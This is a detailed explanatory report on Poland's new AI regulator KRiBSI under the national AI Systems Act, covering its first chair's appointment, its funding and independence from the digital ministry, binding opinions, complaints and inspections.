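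*Państwowa Komisja ds. AI*, an article on the news site OKO.press, credits the organisations with winning the hearing, though it wrongly places the hearing in October. The timing is consistent with this credit, but parliament may already have been planning a hearing when the appeal appeared. The Act does not require a hearing, so the organisations may have to ask again when parliament chooses the next chair.

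Rzeczpospolita reported that Krzypkowska spoke in the Senate for nearly an hour and a half. Civil society representatives asked her about the regulator's independence, help for businesses and the safety of users, including during elections. She described KRiBSI mainly as an office that would give companies legal certainty and help them use AI safely while enforcing the law, and said that innovation did not have to reduce safety. She also argued that a regulator cannot check an AI system properly without knowing what it is like to install one at a client's premises.

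Later that week she told a Sejm committee that KRiBSI should react quickly to alarming stories about AI and publicly explain what was true and what was exaggerated. She gave the example of claims on an online platform that the end of the world, or of the internet, had come.

She was the only candidate, so the hearing could test her knowledge but not show whether someone else would have been better. Law and Justice had far more than the 35 MPs needed to nominate a rival, but did not nominate one.

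The Sejm appointed Krzypkowska on 18 September by 271 votes to 24, with 140 abstentions, according to Rzeczpospolita. The three-fifths rule that the opposition had sought in June would have required 261 of the 435 votes cast, ten fewer than she received. The governing coalition had won no more than 239 votes on contested parts of the bill, so at least 30 or so of her votes probably came from outside it. Most of the abstentions must have come from Law and Justice, whose MPs had wanted a say in the choice, because no other opposition party was large enough to supply them.

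The Senate consented on 24 September, only six days later, according to Bankier.pl's *Polska ma "szeryfa" od AI. Senat zatwierdził szefową nowego urzędu* (2026).

### Krzypkowska's background

Krzypkowska studied at the Warsaw University of Technology's faculty of mathematics and information science and at the University of Warsaw's faculty of philosophy. She worked at Microsoft before joining the digital ministry, where she headed the Department of Research and Innovation. According to Rzeczpospolita, she was responsible for PLLuM, a Polish national language model, and for building two "AI factories" (computing centres for AI developers) in Poznań and Kraków. She also co-wrote the government's AI development policy and was in charge of carrying it out.

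This experience is strong preparation for the technical side of the job. But the first head of this independent regulator came straight from the ministry that drafted the law and that houses and staffs KRiBSI. She told the Senate that she would be independent of the ministry. The law gives her some protection in keeping that promise, because she has a five-year term, can be dismissed only on grounds the law lists, and cannot be removed by the minister.

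Harder cases may involve her own earlier work. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models such as PLLuM, but KRiBSI supervises the systems that Polish offices and companies build on them. If someone complained about a public chatbot based on PLLuM, Krzypkowska would help judge a product that used a model she was once responsible for. She could reasonably leave such a case to the other members, even if Article 24 did not require it.

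In *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026), an interview Rzeczpospolita published on 30 September, the chair said that there are people behind AI's "black boxes", so nobody can shift responsibility for what these systems do onto the technology. She described talk of AI agents taking control as anthropomorphism, arguing that people write today's agents. Her view of responsibility matches the EU AI Act, which places its duties on people and organisations. Her claim that people write agents is less convincing, because programmers write the software around an agent, but the model inside it learns from data, and its developers often cannot predict what it will do.

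### The start-up timetable

According to Rzeczpospolita, parliament had two months from the Act's entry into force to appoint the chair, who had to call the first sitting within three months of the same date. Most of the Act took effect on 11 August 2026, so the deadlines were 11 October and 11 November. Deputy digital minister Dariusz Standerski expected a chair in October and a working commission in November.

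Parliament finished choosing the first chair on 24 September, 17 days before the deadline. In June the Senate had proposed giving each house a month. The Sejm's vote on 18 September would have missed that limit by a week, but the Senate acted quickly enough to make up for the delay.

The first sitting was also on time. KRiBSI's home page had already reported it on 2 November, at least nine days before the deadline. The page listed the sitting below the launch of online services, which suggests the sitting came first and probably took place in October. KRiBSI began to accept complaints on 28 October, so its members had very likely met by the time its enforcement powers began. Wprost's *Organ stojący na straży polskiego AI ma 6 osób* reported that the team had only six people at the start of October, including Krzypkowska, who called it an "official start-up".

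The home page did not list any deputies or announce a competition for the two posts. Under the ordinary procedure, it would have been too early to choose them, because the selection panel needs a representative of the Social Council, and KRiBSI was still recruiting the council's members at the beginning of November. It is doubtful that deputies could have taken office before December.

Without deputies, KRiBSI has at most five members, the chair and the four nominees, and it needs all five for a quorum. If one nominee falls ill and cannot vote remotely, it cannot issue a decision. When all five take a side, Krzypkowska needs the support of at least two nominees to win a vote.

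Only the Social Council can ask the Sejm to dismiss a chair for breaking the conflict-of-interest rules. The council does not exist yet, so nobody can start that procedure against Krzypkowska.

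## Staff, money and independence from the ministry

KRiBSI has members but no office of its own to employ staff, unlike other Polish regulators such as UOKiK and UODO. It relies on employees of the Ministry of Digital Affairs, which also holds the money for KRiBSI's work and promotes the technology that KRiBSI supervises.

### Who does the work

Under Article 43 of the Dziennik Ustaw text, the ministry provides KRiBSI with administrative and secretarial support, and a special unit in the ministry does most of the substantive work. KRiBSI may authorise the unit's employees and contractors to carry out any of its tasks except issuing orders and decisions in infringement cases.

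That leaves a lot for officials to do. The Act seems to let an authorised official issue an individual opinion, even though such an opinion binds KRiBSI. Article 21 may not allow this, since it requires KRiBSI's members to vote on its rulings, but it is unclear whether an opinion counts as a ruling.

Article 50 sets a stricter rule for inspectors. KRiBSI may send only employees of the unit, not contractors, to inspect a company, and the chair signs each inspector's authorisation. If the company later appeals against a fine, another ministry employee may represent KRiBSI in court, and the chair and deputies can also hire outside lawyers.

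Article 43 makes the unit's staff independent while they carry out authorised tasks. It also requires the ministry's director general, who acts for the ministry as employer, to cooperate with KRiBSI's chair on personnel matters. It does not make the staff answer to the chair, although the government wrote in its explanatory statement, on the Sejm's website, that they would. The Act does not specify what happens if the chair wants to hire someone and the director general refuses. An inspector should therefore take no orders from the ministry about a case, but may still depend on it for a pay rise or promotion.

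The ministry had originally planned a more independent arrangement. Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Ocena skutków regulacji* (2025), its impact assessment of the September 2025 draft, provided for a separate Office of the Commission in Warsaw with its own budget and employees. The ministry called this office essential to the proper functioning of an independent regulator and argued that the office should be independent too. The separation would still have been incomplete, because the minister would have issued the office's statute.

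The government dropped the office before it sent the bill to parliament, and the explanatory statement gives no reason. The most likely reasons are cost and speed, because a ministry already has a building, a payroll and a personnel department, and the Act gave the minister only two months to get the new unit running.

Under Article 55, KRiBSI can ask institutions that the minister controls or supervises for technical help with an inspection. These include the research institute IDEAS and NASK, a state institute for computer networks. According to the explanatory statement, this is meant for cases where the ministry's own staff lack the right specialist. KRiBSI pays a flat rate of 1.5% of the average monthly wage in the business sector each time, so the help is almost free. Because the institutions answer to the minister, their help does little to make KRiBSI more independent of the ministry.

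### The budget and who must cut it

Article 126 limits how much the state may spend as a result of the Act in each of its first ten years. The limits add up to 247.79 million złoty.

| Year | Limit (million złoty) | Main EU rules that become enforceable |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 9.30 | Prohibited practices and transparency duties |
| 2027 | 23.74 | High-risk systems in the Annex III fields, from 2 December |
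| 2028 | 24.17 | High-risk systems in Annex I products, from 2 August |
| 2029 | 24.89 | – |
| 2030 | 25.63 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities, from 2 August |
| 2031 | 26.39 | – |
| 2032 | 27.18 | – |
| 2033 | 27.99 | – |
| 2034 | 28.82 | – |
| 2035 | 29.68 | – |

These are ceilings on spending, so KRiBSI may receive less. They also cover everything the Act costs the state budget, which may include the ministry's own work.

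KRiBSI's spending limit rises by only 1.8% from 2027 to 2028, even though its work will grow. 2028 will be the first full year of the rules for AI in hiring, lending and education, and the rules for regulated products begin that August. After 2028 the limit rises by about 3% a year, which may cover inflation but leaves little for extra staff. If specialists' pay rises faster than that, KRiBSI will have to employ fewer of them. The government expects other authorities to take over part of the supervision of high-risk systems, which would ease the problem but requires another law.

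The Act does not fix the number of posts, so the budget per post depends on how many people the ministry hires. The 2027 limit would allow about 475,000 złoty per post with 50 posts, or about 237,000 złoty (just under 20,000 a month) with 100. This would have to cover software, outside experts and travel as well as salaries and employers' contributions. KRiBSI started with a team of six at the beginning of October.

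The Act fixes the pay of KRiBSI's leaders. The chair earns 8 times the base amount for the civil service, which parliament sets in the annual budget act, and each deputy earns 7 times. Their salaries come from the digital minister's part of the budget, but the minister cannot cut them to punish an unwelcome decision.

The minister monitors spending, but if it exceeds the limit for a year, or threatens to, the chair must reduce the cost of carrying out the Act. This protects KRiBSI to some extent, because the minister does not choose which inspections to cancel. It also makes the chair responsible for a budget that the ministry largely controls.

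According to the explanatory statement, funding cuts would not remove any of KRiBSI's legal duties, but it might have to set priorities or postpone some tasks. It could not safely postpone individual opinions, because an applicant wins by default if KRiBSI misses the deadline. Planned inspections and educational work would be easier to delay, so a shortage of money would probably hurt enforcement first.

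KRiBSI cannot cover a funding shortage with fines, because under Article 106 they go to the state budget. This rule is sensible because a regulator funded by its fines would have a reason to impose more of them. The 150 złoty fee for an individual opinion goes to the ministry.

### The Social Council

The Social Council is meant to bring outside views into this system. It has 9 to 15 unpaid members, whom KRiBSI chooses for two-year terms from candidates put forward by:

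- the local-government side of the joint commission of central and local government
- the Commissioner for Human Rights (the Ombudsman) and the commissioners for children, for patients and for small and medium-sized businesses
- the Chief Labour Inspector
- chambers of commerce in AI, digital services, media, finance and related fields
- the large trade union organisations and employers' associations
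- universities and research institutions
- registered foundations and associations that work on subjects such as AI, human rights, digital education or information security, or that manage authors' copyrights collectively

Commission members must have knowledge and experience of AI, for example in computing, data protection or human rights law, and no conviction for an intentional crime.

The council gives opinions on matters KRiBSI refers to it, within a deadline KRiBSI sets, and can also issue opinions on its own initiative. It can pass on requests to open infringement proceedings. An opinion needs a majority of all members, not just those present, so a council of nine needs five votes and a council of fifteen needs eight. KRiBSI must publish the opinions but may ignore them.

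The council's opinions don't bind KRiBSI because the government wants it to decide on the basis of its own analysis. Binding opinions would also raise the same problem as a seat for business on KRiBSI, because council members may come from companies that it supervises. But KRiBSI doesn't have to explain why it rejects an opinion, so the council may never learn whether anyone took its arguments seriously.

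Trade unions gained a much smaller role than some people wanted. In consultation comments on the government portal gov.pl, one respondent asked for unions to have access to detailed information and a right to review AI systems at work regularly and demand changes. The official reply was that the bill's purpose was to put the EU rules into practice. Under the Act, the large union organisations can nominate candidates to the council.

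The council can ask the Sejm to dismiss KRiBSI's chair over a conflict of interest, and KRiBSI cannot ignore this power. But the chair leads KRiBSI, which selects the council's members. KRiBSI also adopts the council's rules of procedure and chooses its chair and deputy chair from two candidates the council proposes for each post.

KRiBSI can dismiss a council member for breaching confidentiality, for acting in a way that could create a conflict of interest, or for public activity incompatible with work on the council. Disagreement alone is not a ground for dismissal, but the last ground is vague, and an activist who campaigned loudly against one of KRiBSI's decisions might have to argue that campaigning is compatible with membership.

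### What Article 70 requires

Article 70 of the EU AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently, impartially and without bias. They must also have adequate money and equipment, and enough staff with a thorough knowledge of AI and the related law.

When the government ruled out the digital minister as supervisor, it took the view that the supervisor must be independent of the government administration. That view makes it hard to justify staffing the supervisor with the minister's employees.

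The government's reading of Article 70 is probably too strict. The wording does not exclude ministries. The article also applies the same standard to the notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that assess high-risk systems, a role Poland gave to the digital minister. If Article 70 excluded ministers, the Polish Act would violate it. A more plausible reading is that a ministry may be involved if nobody can put pressure on the people who handle individual cases.

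The EU sets much stricter rules for data protection authorities. The General Data Protection Regulation requires each authority to choose its own staff, who take direction only from that authority, and to have a separate public budget. KRiBSI's arrangement would probably not meet these requirements, but the EU AI Act contains no similar ones.

The Polish Act meets the looser standard fairly well on paper. It declares the members independent, as well as the ministry's staff when they work under authorisation. The chair has a fixed term that a minister cannot end. KRiBSI reports to the Sejm, not to the government. By 31 March each year, the chair must submit a report on the previous year's inspections, opinions and decisions, including final court judgments that went against KRiBSI. The report also covers finances and the leaders' pay, and the chair must publish it.

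Article 27 also helps protect KRiBSI's resources. The chair issues an order setting out what KRiBSI needs to meet the staffing and resource requirements in Article 70 of the EU AI Act, and reviews this every year. If KRiBSI falls short, the minister must take steps to fix the problem. The chair also sends the European Commission the report on resources that the EU AI Act requires. If a minister left KRiBSI short of staff, there would therefore be a record of it in both Warsaw and Brussels. But the Polish law sets no deadline for the minister's steps, and the spending limits still apply.

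### The ministry's other interests

The ministry has a stake in the success of Polish AI. Article 103 lets the minister use state and EU money to fund AI research and development, including work to prepare the results for use. Institutions the minister supervises, such as IDEAS, carry out this work. The minister also recommends good practices for using AI and may provide the technical infrastructure for the regulatory sandbox.

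The same deputy minister and department have worked on both regulating and promoting AI. The September 2025 assessment lists Dariusz Standerski as the deputy minister responsible for the AI bill and Krzypkowska, then director of the Department of Research and Innovation, as the official to contact about it. Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Ocena skutków regulacji* (2026), an April assessment of a new national policy on AI development, also names Standerski and the department, which had a different director by then.

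None of this is improper, and much of the ministry's research is outside KRiBSI's remit until someone tests a system in real-world conditions. A conflict would arise if a publicly funded product went into use and someone complained about it. Slow recruitment or a missing expert could then weaken the case without any order from the minister or other interference.

Article 7 creates a milder version of the problem by requiring ministers to send KRiBSI their draft laws and other government documents on AI for its opinion. When the digital ministry sends a draft, the ministry's own employees may have to write any criticism of it.

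The hardest case would be an inspection of the ministry itself, because every inspector would be a ministry employee. Article 50 applies the ordinary rules on impartiality to inspectors, so there would be a good argument for excluding all of them, and the Act provides no other Polish inspectors to replace them. The rule allowing officials from another EU country or the European Commission to take part in certain inspections is for cross-border cases. Parliament could have solved this by letting KRiBSI borrow inspectors from UOKiK or UODO when the ministry is a party.

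The government defended the presence of ministers' representatives at KRiBSI's sittings as a way to coordinate its work with KRiBSI's and react faster to threats. But the Act's rule on excluding people with a conflict of interest covers only KRiBSI's members, so it does not clearly stop a digital ministry official from listening while the members discuss one of the ministry's own projects.

### Which objections still apply

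Some of the early criticism no longer applies, such as KIG's worry about the selection committee in the first draft. But another objection from business still does, because the four nominees remain unpaid. Konfederacja Lewiatan (2025) argued that good experts would be reluctant to serve without pay, which would make KRiBSI less effective. It also criticised leaving pay to the institutions that send the nominees. The ministry, by contrast, counted the unpaid members as a saving in its September 2025 assessment.

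Konfederacja Lewiatan's argument has become stronger since the group made it. Until KRiBSI has deputies, every decision needs all four nominees, who have to read the new regulator's files on top of their main jobs. An employer who disliked their votes could give them less time for this work. Even a modest fee for each sitting would have made them a little less dependent on their offices.

UODO's lack of a seat on the commission also remains open to criticism. Its president, Mirosław Wróblewski (2026), wrote to the Sejm's chancellery about the bill after the government adopted it on 31 March. The government said it chose the four nominating authorities because they are key to supervising digital technology. By that measure, UODO should have a seat too. A UODO nominee would also have come from an authority that EU law requires to be independent of the government.

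## Asking the commission for a binding opinion

A company that is unsure how the EU AI Act applies to its product can ask KRiBSI for an individual opinion. The procedure has been open since 28 October 2026. The explanatory statement on the Sejm's website says that the government introduced it because the rules on AI are complex and can be hard to interpret.

### What an application must contain

Under Article 9 of the Dziennik Ustaw text, anyone who has to comply with the EU AI Act or the Polish Act can apply for a binding opinion. Anyone whose plans would bring them under those rules can also apply, so a start-up can ask before it has built anything. A rejected job applicant cannot use the procedure to find out whether an employer's software is legal, because the rules place no duties on job applicants.

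An application consists of:

- a full description of the facts or plans, limited to one issue
- the applicant's own view of how the law applies to them
- the applicant's name, address and registration numbers
- a declaration that no other authority or court is dealing with the same facts in a case against the applicant
- proof that the applicant has paid the 150 złoty fee

The applicant's own view is the most important part of the application. It becomes the official answer if KRiBSI misses its deadline, so a careful applicant will write it as if drafting the opinion.

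If an application is incomplete, KRiBSI gives the applicant seven days to supply what is missing. If the applicant doesn't, KRiBSI leaves the application unanswered. Article 9 makes no exception for failed applications, so the 30-day wait between applications still runs from the failed filing, and a mistake can delay the applicant by a month. The wait applies to each applicant separately, so a corporate group with ten subsidiaries could file ten applications a month if each subsidiary has its own duties under the rules.

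The government said the fee would discourage people from using opinions as free legal advice. But the fee is about €35, far less than a lawyer costs, so the 30-day wait probably limits demand more.

KRiBSI may not give an opinion on facts that are part of a pending case, including one of its own, or that an authority or court has already ruled on. A company under investigation therefore cannot apply for an opinion to protect itself. If an applicant lies in the declaration about pending cases, the opinion has no legal effect. The opinion covers only the facts in the application, so an applicant who misdescribes the product gains little from it.

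### The deadline and what silence means

KRiBSI must issue and deliver its opinion within 30 days of the filing, or within 60 days if the case is especially complicated. It must tell the applicant that it considers the case complicated, but Article 12 sets no deadline for that notice. An applicant who hears nothing for 30 days could reasonably argue that a later notice has no effect, because by then the opinion already exists.

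If KRiBSI misses the deadline, the applicant's view becomes the opinion and the applicant gets the fee back. The government argued that this rule on silence strengthens applicants' position and pushes KRiBSI to work efficiently. The rule does not apply to the faster opinions available to companies that have completed the regulatory sandbox.

The wording leaves room for disputes about whether KRiBSI met the deadline. The 30-day period runs from the day of filing, and nothing in the article pauses it while an applicant supplies missing documents or KRiBSI consults another authority. On a literal reading, KRiBSI could lose a week to the applicant's mistake. KRiBSI must both issue and deliver the opinion by the deadline, but the rule on silence mentions only a failure to issue. If KRiBSI signs an opinion on the last day and the applicant receives it two days later, the applicant can argue that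 it was late, while KRiBSI can answer that the rule on silence doesn't apply because it issued the opinion on time.

For applications filed on the day the procedure opened, the ordinary deadline was 27 November 2026. It is unclear whether KRiBSI had issued any opinions by early December. Its first annual report, due by 31 March 2027, must give the number of opinions for 2026. The Act does not say whether to count opinions that arise automatically when KRiBSI misses its deadline. Leaving them out would hide how often this happens.

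### Whom an opinion binds

An opinion binds KRiBSI in the applicant's case, on the facts the applicant described. Another company with an almost identical product can read the published version and expect similar treatment, but it has no right to that treatment.

Article 13 also makes the opinion binding on the "other state bodies" mentioned in the rule that lets KRiBSI consult them. That phrase could mean every body KRiBSI might have consulted, or only those it did consult. The government wanted to reduce the risk that different institutions would judge the same facts differently, which supports the broader reading. But it would be odd to bind an authority that never heard about the case. On the narrower reading, an opinion that results from silence may well bind KRiBSI alone.

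The Act does not oblige the applicant to follow an unfavourable opinion from KRiBSI, but a company that ignores one would find it hard to claim an innocent mistake. The applicant cannot challenge the opinion in the Competition Court, because Article 65 does not list opinions among the acts that can be appealed. The ordinary administrative courts can review some official acts that are not formal decisions, but it is uncertain whether they would review these opinions.

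### How KRiBSI can change its mind

Article 15 gives KRiBSI three ways to correct or end an opinion:

- **Change:** KRiBSI can replace an incorrect opinion with a new assessment of the same facts. It must take account of new law, court judgments and guidance from the European Commission or the European AI Board, which brings together representatives of the member states.
- **Revocation:** KRiBSI can cancel an incorrect opinion, or one it should not have issued because of a pending or finished case.
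- **Lapse:** KRiBSI can declare that an opinion has expired because it conflicts with a general explanation issued while the law was the same.

Whichever method KRiBSI uses, following the opinion before that point must not harm the applicant. This protection is the main benefit of an opinion. But the Act provides no transition period afterwards, so a company that loses its opinion may have to comply at once.

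KRiBSI may not change an opinion that has had, or could have, irreversible effects. A broad reading of this ban would protect almost any opinion on which a company had based an investment. But the ban mentions only changes, so KRiBSI could apparently still revoke the same opinion, which would often be worse for the company. The government defended the ban as a way to protect people's trust in the state, and a court might extend the ban to revocation for that reason.

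KRiBSI needs a formal order to revoke an opinion or declare that it has lapsed. Its members must vote on the order with a quorum of five, even though a wrong opinion can arise without anyone acting. The applicant cannot file an interlocutory appeal against the order.

### General explanations

KRiBSI can also publish general explanations of the rules under Article 16, on its own initiative or on request. These explanations are meant for everyone and should help authorities and companies apply the law consistently.

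| | Individual opinion | General explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | Anyone the rules cover or would cover | No stated limit |
| Subject | One applicant's facts or plans | An important question about applying the rules |
| Fee | 150 złoty | None |
| Deadline | 30 or 60 days | None |
| If KRiBSI does not reply | The applicant's view counts as the opinion | No stated consequence |
| Binding on KRiBSI | Yes | No, according to the government |
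| Express protection for those who follow it | Yes, for the applicant | No |

A trade union could ask KRiBSI to explain the rules on recruitment software, but could not force it to answer. If a company followed an explanation and KRiBSI later took a different view, the company could cite the explanation in its defence but would not have Article 15's protection.

KRiBSI can use a non-binding explanation to end a binding opinion, so explanations are more powerful than the government suggested when it called them instructional and educational. This at least lets KRiBSI correct a series of inconsistent opinions by settling the general question first.

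KRiBSI must publish its explanations as well as its opinions, and indicate whether they are still current. It must also announce new judgments or EU guidance that affect them. The government hoped that publication would reduce the number of similar applications. An opinion that results from KRiBSI's silence may do little to reduce that number, because KRiBSI has written nothing to publish and the Act does not specify whether it should publish the applicant's view instead.

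Rzeczpospolita reported that Krzypkowska said at her Senate hearing that KRiBSI would use general explanations in its first months. This is a sensible choice for a small team, since one good explanation could make dozens of individual applications unnecessary.

### An example: a tool that sorts job applications

Suppose a software company in Kraków is developing a tool that it wants to launch in January 2028, after the high-risk requirements begin to apply. The tool reads job applications and sorts them into two folders by whether the candidate states they hold a licence the job legally requires. A recruiter is supposed to check both folders.

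The company has reason to be unsure. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications" as high-risk. But systems that pose no significant risk are exempt, and these can include systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. The regulation's recitals give the example of sorting documents into categories. A system that profiles people, for instance by predicting how well they would do the job, is never exempt.

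The company files its application on Monday 11 January 2027. The application describes what data the tool reads, how it chooses a folder and what the recruiter sees. It asks whether the tool will be high-risk, and argues that the tool performs a narrow procedural task and does not profile anyone. The company should also mention facts that weaken its case, such as that busy recruiters might never open the second folder. If it leaves them out, KRiBSI could later say that the opinion was about a different product.

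KRiBSI has until 10 February to answer, or until 12 March if it tells the company that the case is especially complicated. The company can file its next question on 11 February at the earliest.

KRiBSI may well disagree with the company. In her September interview with Rzeczpospolita, Krzypkowska said she wanted to concentrate on present-day risks, such as AI that decides whether someone gets a job. If the answer is unfavourable, the company still has more than ten months to redesign the tool or prepare for the high-risk requirements.

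If 10 February passes without an opinion or a notice that the case is complicated, the company's argument becomes the opinion. KRiBSI must refund the 150 złoty by 12 March. The Act does not provide for a certificate, so the company should keep proof of what it filed and when. It must still document its reliance on the exemption and register the tool.

Article 15 protects only the applicant, not an employer who buys the tool. The employer has its own duties as a deployer, so a cautious employer would apply for its own opinion.

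Suppose that in March 2028 the European Commission says in published guidance that tools of this kind are high-risk. The company's opinion does not end automatically. KRiBSI has to announce that the guidance affects the opinion, and can then change or revoke it. KRiBSI could also adopt the European Commission's view in a general explanation and declare that the opinion has lapsed.

If KRiBSI revokes the opinion in May 2028, it should not punish the company for sales between January and May. Any sales after the revocation would have to meet the high-risk requirements, which the company could hardly manage in a week. The company would probably have to suspend sales, so it would be wise to start preparing when the guidance appears.

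### Can silence protect a company that is wrong?

The example is harder if the company's reading was wrong from the start and KRiBSI did not answer in time. The company looks safe under the Polish Act alone, because the Act treats silence as an opinion and its protection for applicants has no exception for wrong opinions.

But the EU AI Act applies directly, and a Polish authority cannot exempt anyone from it, whether by issuing an opinion or by failing to reply. In a comparable competition case, Schenker (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company could not escape a fine just because a national authority's decision had led it to think its conduct was legal. A company that relies on silence has a weaker excuse, since no official actually agreed with it.

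Poland could reasonably reply that its rule does not change anyone's duties and only spares people who asked in good faith and waited for an answer. The EU AI Act leaves many of the rules on penalties to the member states, and it tells authorities to consider whether an infringement was intentional or negligent when setting a fine.

This argument is fairly strong for the sorting tool because the law on it is unclear. It would be much weaker for an employer who claimed that the ban on reading employees' emotions did not cover measuring their motivation. If silence protected that employer from any penalty, Poland would struggle to show that its penalties were effective, as the regulation requires. A court would probably refuse to apply the Polish protection in such a case.

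Even where the protection holds, it mainly protects the company against KRiBSI. The German authorities could still act if the Kraków company sold its tool in Germany, and a rejected candidate could still sue an employer for discrimination. A written opinion might at least persuade a foreign regulator or a judge, because KRiBSI has to give legal reasons, whereas an opinion that results from KRiBSI's silence contains only the company's own argument.

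## Complaints and inspections

A rejected job applicant who suspects that an employer's software is illegal can file a complaint with KRiBSI. The AI Systems Act has few rules on what KRiBSI must do with a complaint. The act's rules on inspections are much more detailed, and most of them protect the company being inspected.

### Filing a complaint

Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think someone has broken the regulation. Article 59 of the Dziennik Ustaw text sets out the Polish procedure. Complainants don't have to show that the system harmed them, so a trade union can complain about monitoring software in a warehouse and a company can complain about a competitor's chatbot.

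A complaint must contain:

- the name of the AI system or a description of it
- the name and electronic address of the organisation responsible, if the complainant can find them out
- the relevant facts, and why the complainant thinks they break the EU AI Act or the Polish Act
- any other information the complainant considers important, including evidence they gathered themselves

Complainants must file electronically, or on paper if they cannot do so. Article 59 sets no fee.

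The draft of February 2025 required a complaint to name the AI system. Rzeczpospolita's *Skarga przewidziana w AI Act nie poprawia sytuacji obywateli* (2025) pointed out that someone who comes across a suspicious system online may not know its name. The final Act improves on the draft by allowing a description instead, but it still doesn't specify what happens to an incomplete complaint.

The list also leaves out the complainant's name and address. An employee who fears their employer's reaction could argue that this allows anonymous complaints, though KRiBSI would then have no way to ask for missing details.

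### What the complainant does not get

Krzypkowska told Rzeczpospolita on 28 October that KRiBSI must consider every complaint. If it finds that a breach may have occurred, Article 58 requires it to open proceedings. But Article 59 sets no deadline and does not require KRiBSI to acknowledge the complaint, report the result or explain why it took no action.

Under Article 60, only those against whom KRiBSI opens proceedings are parties to them. A complainant therefore lacks a party's rights to read the file, propose evidence and appeal. If KRiBSI does nothing, there is no decision to challenge. If it finds a breach but orders too little, the complainant cannot appeal, although the company can.

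The six-month limit on proceedings starts when the company receives the order opening them. This may be long after the complaint, and many complaints will never lead to such an order. Rzeczpospolita wrote in July that a citizen could notify KRiBSI, and that proceedings would end within six months in a decision open to appeal. That is accurate for the company, but it makes the procedure sound more generous to the person complaining than it is.

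An earlier draft of the Act would have required KRiBSI to tell complainants when it had received their complaint, opened proceedings and ended them. Poland's Ombudsman, Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich (2025), described these rights in a March 2025 letter to deputy digital minister Dariusz Standerski and called them too limited. The articles on complaints in the final Act do not include them.

The Ombudsman's office argued that the draft treated complainants like people passing on a tip, although many would be trying to protect their own rights and might later claim compensation. It asked the ministry to decide what status complainants should have and to give them matching rights, such as access to the file and an appeal. It also suggested an explicit right to complain about KRiBSI's actions or failure to act.

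The wording of Article 85 favours the government. It requires authorities to take complaints into account in their market surveillance and to handle them under their own procedures, but it does not entitle the complainant to a decision. The EU's data protection law gives complainants much stronger rights, so EU legislators evidently knew how to provide them. However, Article 85 did not prevent Poland from giving complainants a right to a decision.

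The table compares three kinds of complaint. The general administrative complaint is an old Polish procedure. According to both the Ombudsman's letter and the newspaper article of February 2025, it was better for citizens than what the draft offered.

| | Complaint to KRiBSI | Data protection complaint to UODO | General administrative complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can file | Anyone | The person whose data the case concerns | Anyone |
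| Time limit | None | News of progress or the outcome within three months | One month |
| Reasons for a rejection | Not required | Required | Required |
| Is the complainant a party? | No | Yes | No |
| Can the complainant go to court over the result? | No clear route | Yes | No |

The general complaint mainly concerns the conduct of public authorities, so it is a weaker comparison than its supporters suggest and would do little for someone with a grievance about a private company's software. The comparison with UODO is more useful. UODO's narrower procedure partly explains why the two bodies treat complainants differently, since KRiBSI could hardly make everyone who objects to an AI system a party to proceedings. But parliament could have kept the complaint open to all and given extra rights to people directly affected by the system.

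Many of these people can use both procedures. For example, an employee whose employer analyses recordings of their voice can complain to KRiBSI about the AI system and to UODO about the use of their data, but only the complaint to UODO gives them a right to an answer.

A complainant can also seek help from a body with more power. Under the Act, the Social Council can request infringement proceedings once it exists. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights and appear on a list drawn up by KRiBSI's chair can request both infringement proceedings and inspections. A campaign group might also try to join proceedings under a general rule in the Code of Administrative Procedure that admits social organisations in the public interest, but it is uncertain whether that rule applies given Article 60's narrow definition of a party.

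If the complainant sues the company instead, Article 18 allows KRiBSI to give the court its view of the case when the public interest justifies it. This could help a claimant who cannot afford a technical expert, but KRiBSI decides whether to give its view.

The government illustrated the procedure with a bank's AI system rejecting a customer's loan application. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Rząd wreszcie przyjął projekt ustawy wdrażającej AI Act*, KRiBSI's staff would look "under the bonnet" and check whether everything was legal. That promise is premature, because the high-risk requirements for credit scoring do not apply yet. Even when they do, KRiBSI will not be able to grant the loan.

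### How an inspection begins

KRiBSI can inspect companies under plans it has approved, in response to information such as a complaint, or as part of its general monitoring. Krzypkowska told Rzeczpospolita in September that complaints would also shape the inspection plans, along with suggestions from the Social Council and the authorities represented on KRiBSI.

She described an inspection as a stage before infringement proceedings, meant to check how an organisation works. An inspection cannot itself end in a fine.

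Article 49 requires KRiBSI to notify the company at least seven days before inspecting it. Where the Act has no rule, inspections of businesses follow the general law on entrepreneurs. That law limits how many days a year one authority may spend inspecting the same business, and lets the business object within three working days if the authority breaks certain rules on inspections. People who are not in business can object in a similar way. Where the Act has no rule for public bodies, their inspections follow the law on inspections in the government administration.

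The inspector's authorisation states the subject of the inspection, the start date and the expected end date. Before starting, the inspector must declare in writing that no close relative or partner runs a business or does work that KRiBSI is inspecting or likely to inspect. Taken literally, this requirement could rule out an inspector whose husband works at a large bank.

Inspections are normally remote. The company sends documents, gives access to its systems and answers questions online. This suits a regulator with few staff but makes it easier for the company to show only what it wants.

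KRiBSI can order a visit to the company's premises, waive the seven days' notice, or both. To do so, it needs a reasonable suspicion, or a significant probability, that the system causes harm to life, health, safety or fundamental rights. That should be fairly easy to show for software that reads employees' emotions, since the ban exists to protect their rights, but it would be harder for an advertisement with an unlabelled deepfake of a landscape.

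These orders need a vote of KRiBSI's members, so until the deputies take office, one absent nominee can delay a surprise visit.

The condition of suspected harm may be stricter than EU lawmakers intended. The EU's general regulation on market surveillance, which also applies to AI systems, requires member states to give their authorities the power to make unannounced visits and does not limit that power to cases of suspected harm. Article 74 of the EU AI Act adds that authorities may exercise this power remotely where appropriate. KRiBSI could argue that it has this wider power because Article 6 of the Polish Act gives it the tasks and powers of a market surveillance authority under the EU AI Act. A company would reply that parliament set a specific condition and KRiBSI must respect it.

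In specially justified cases, KRiBSI can ask the police to keep order during an inspection, or ask institutions under the digital minister to help with technical questions. It must ask in writing seven days before the planned start, or three days before in urgent cases. The inspection can still come as a surprise to the company.

### What inspectors can see

Article 52 gives inspectors broad access to anything connected with the subject of the inspection. They can demand documents, e-mails, storage devices and access to computer systems, make copies, and ask for oral or written explanations. They may film or record the inspection if they tell the company first. The company must provide the information inspectors need, and it can be penalised separately for obstruction.

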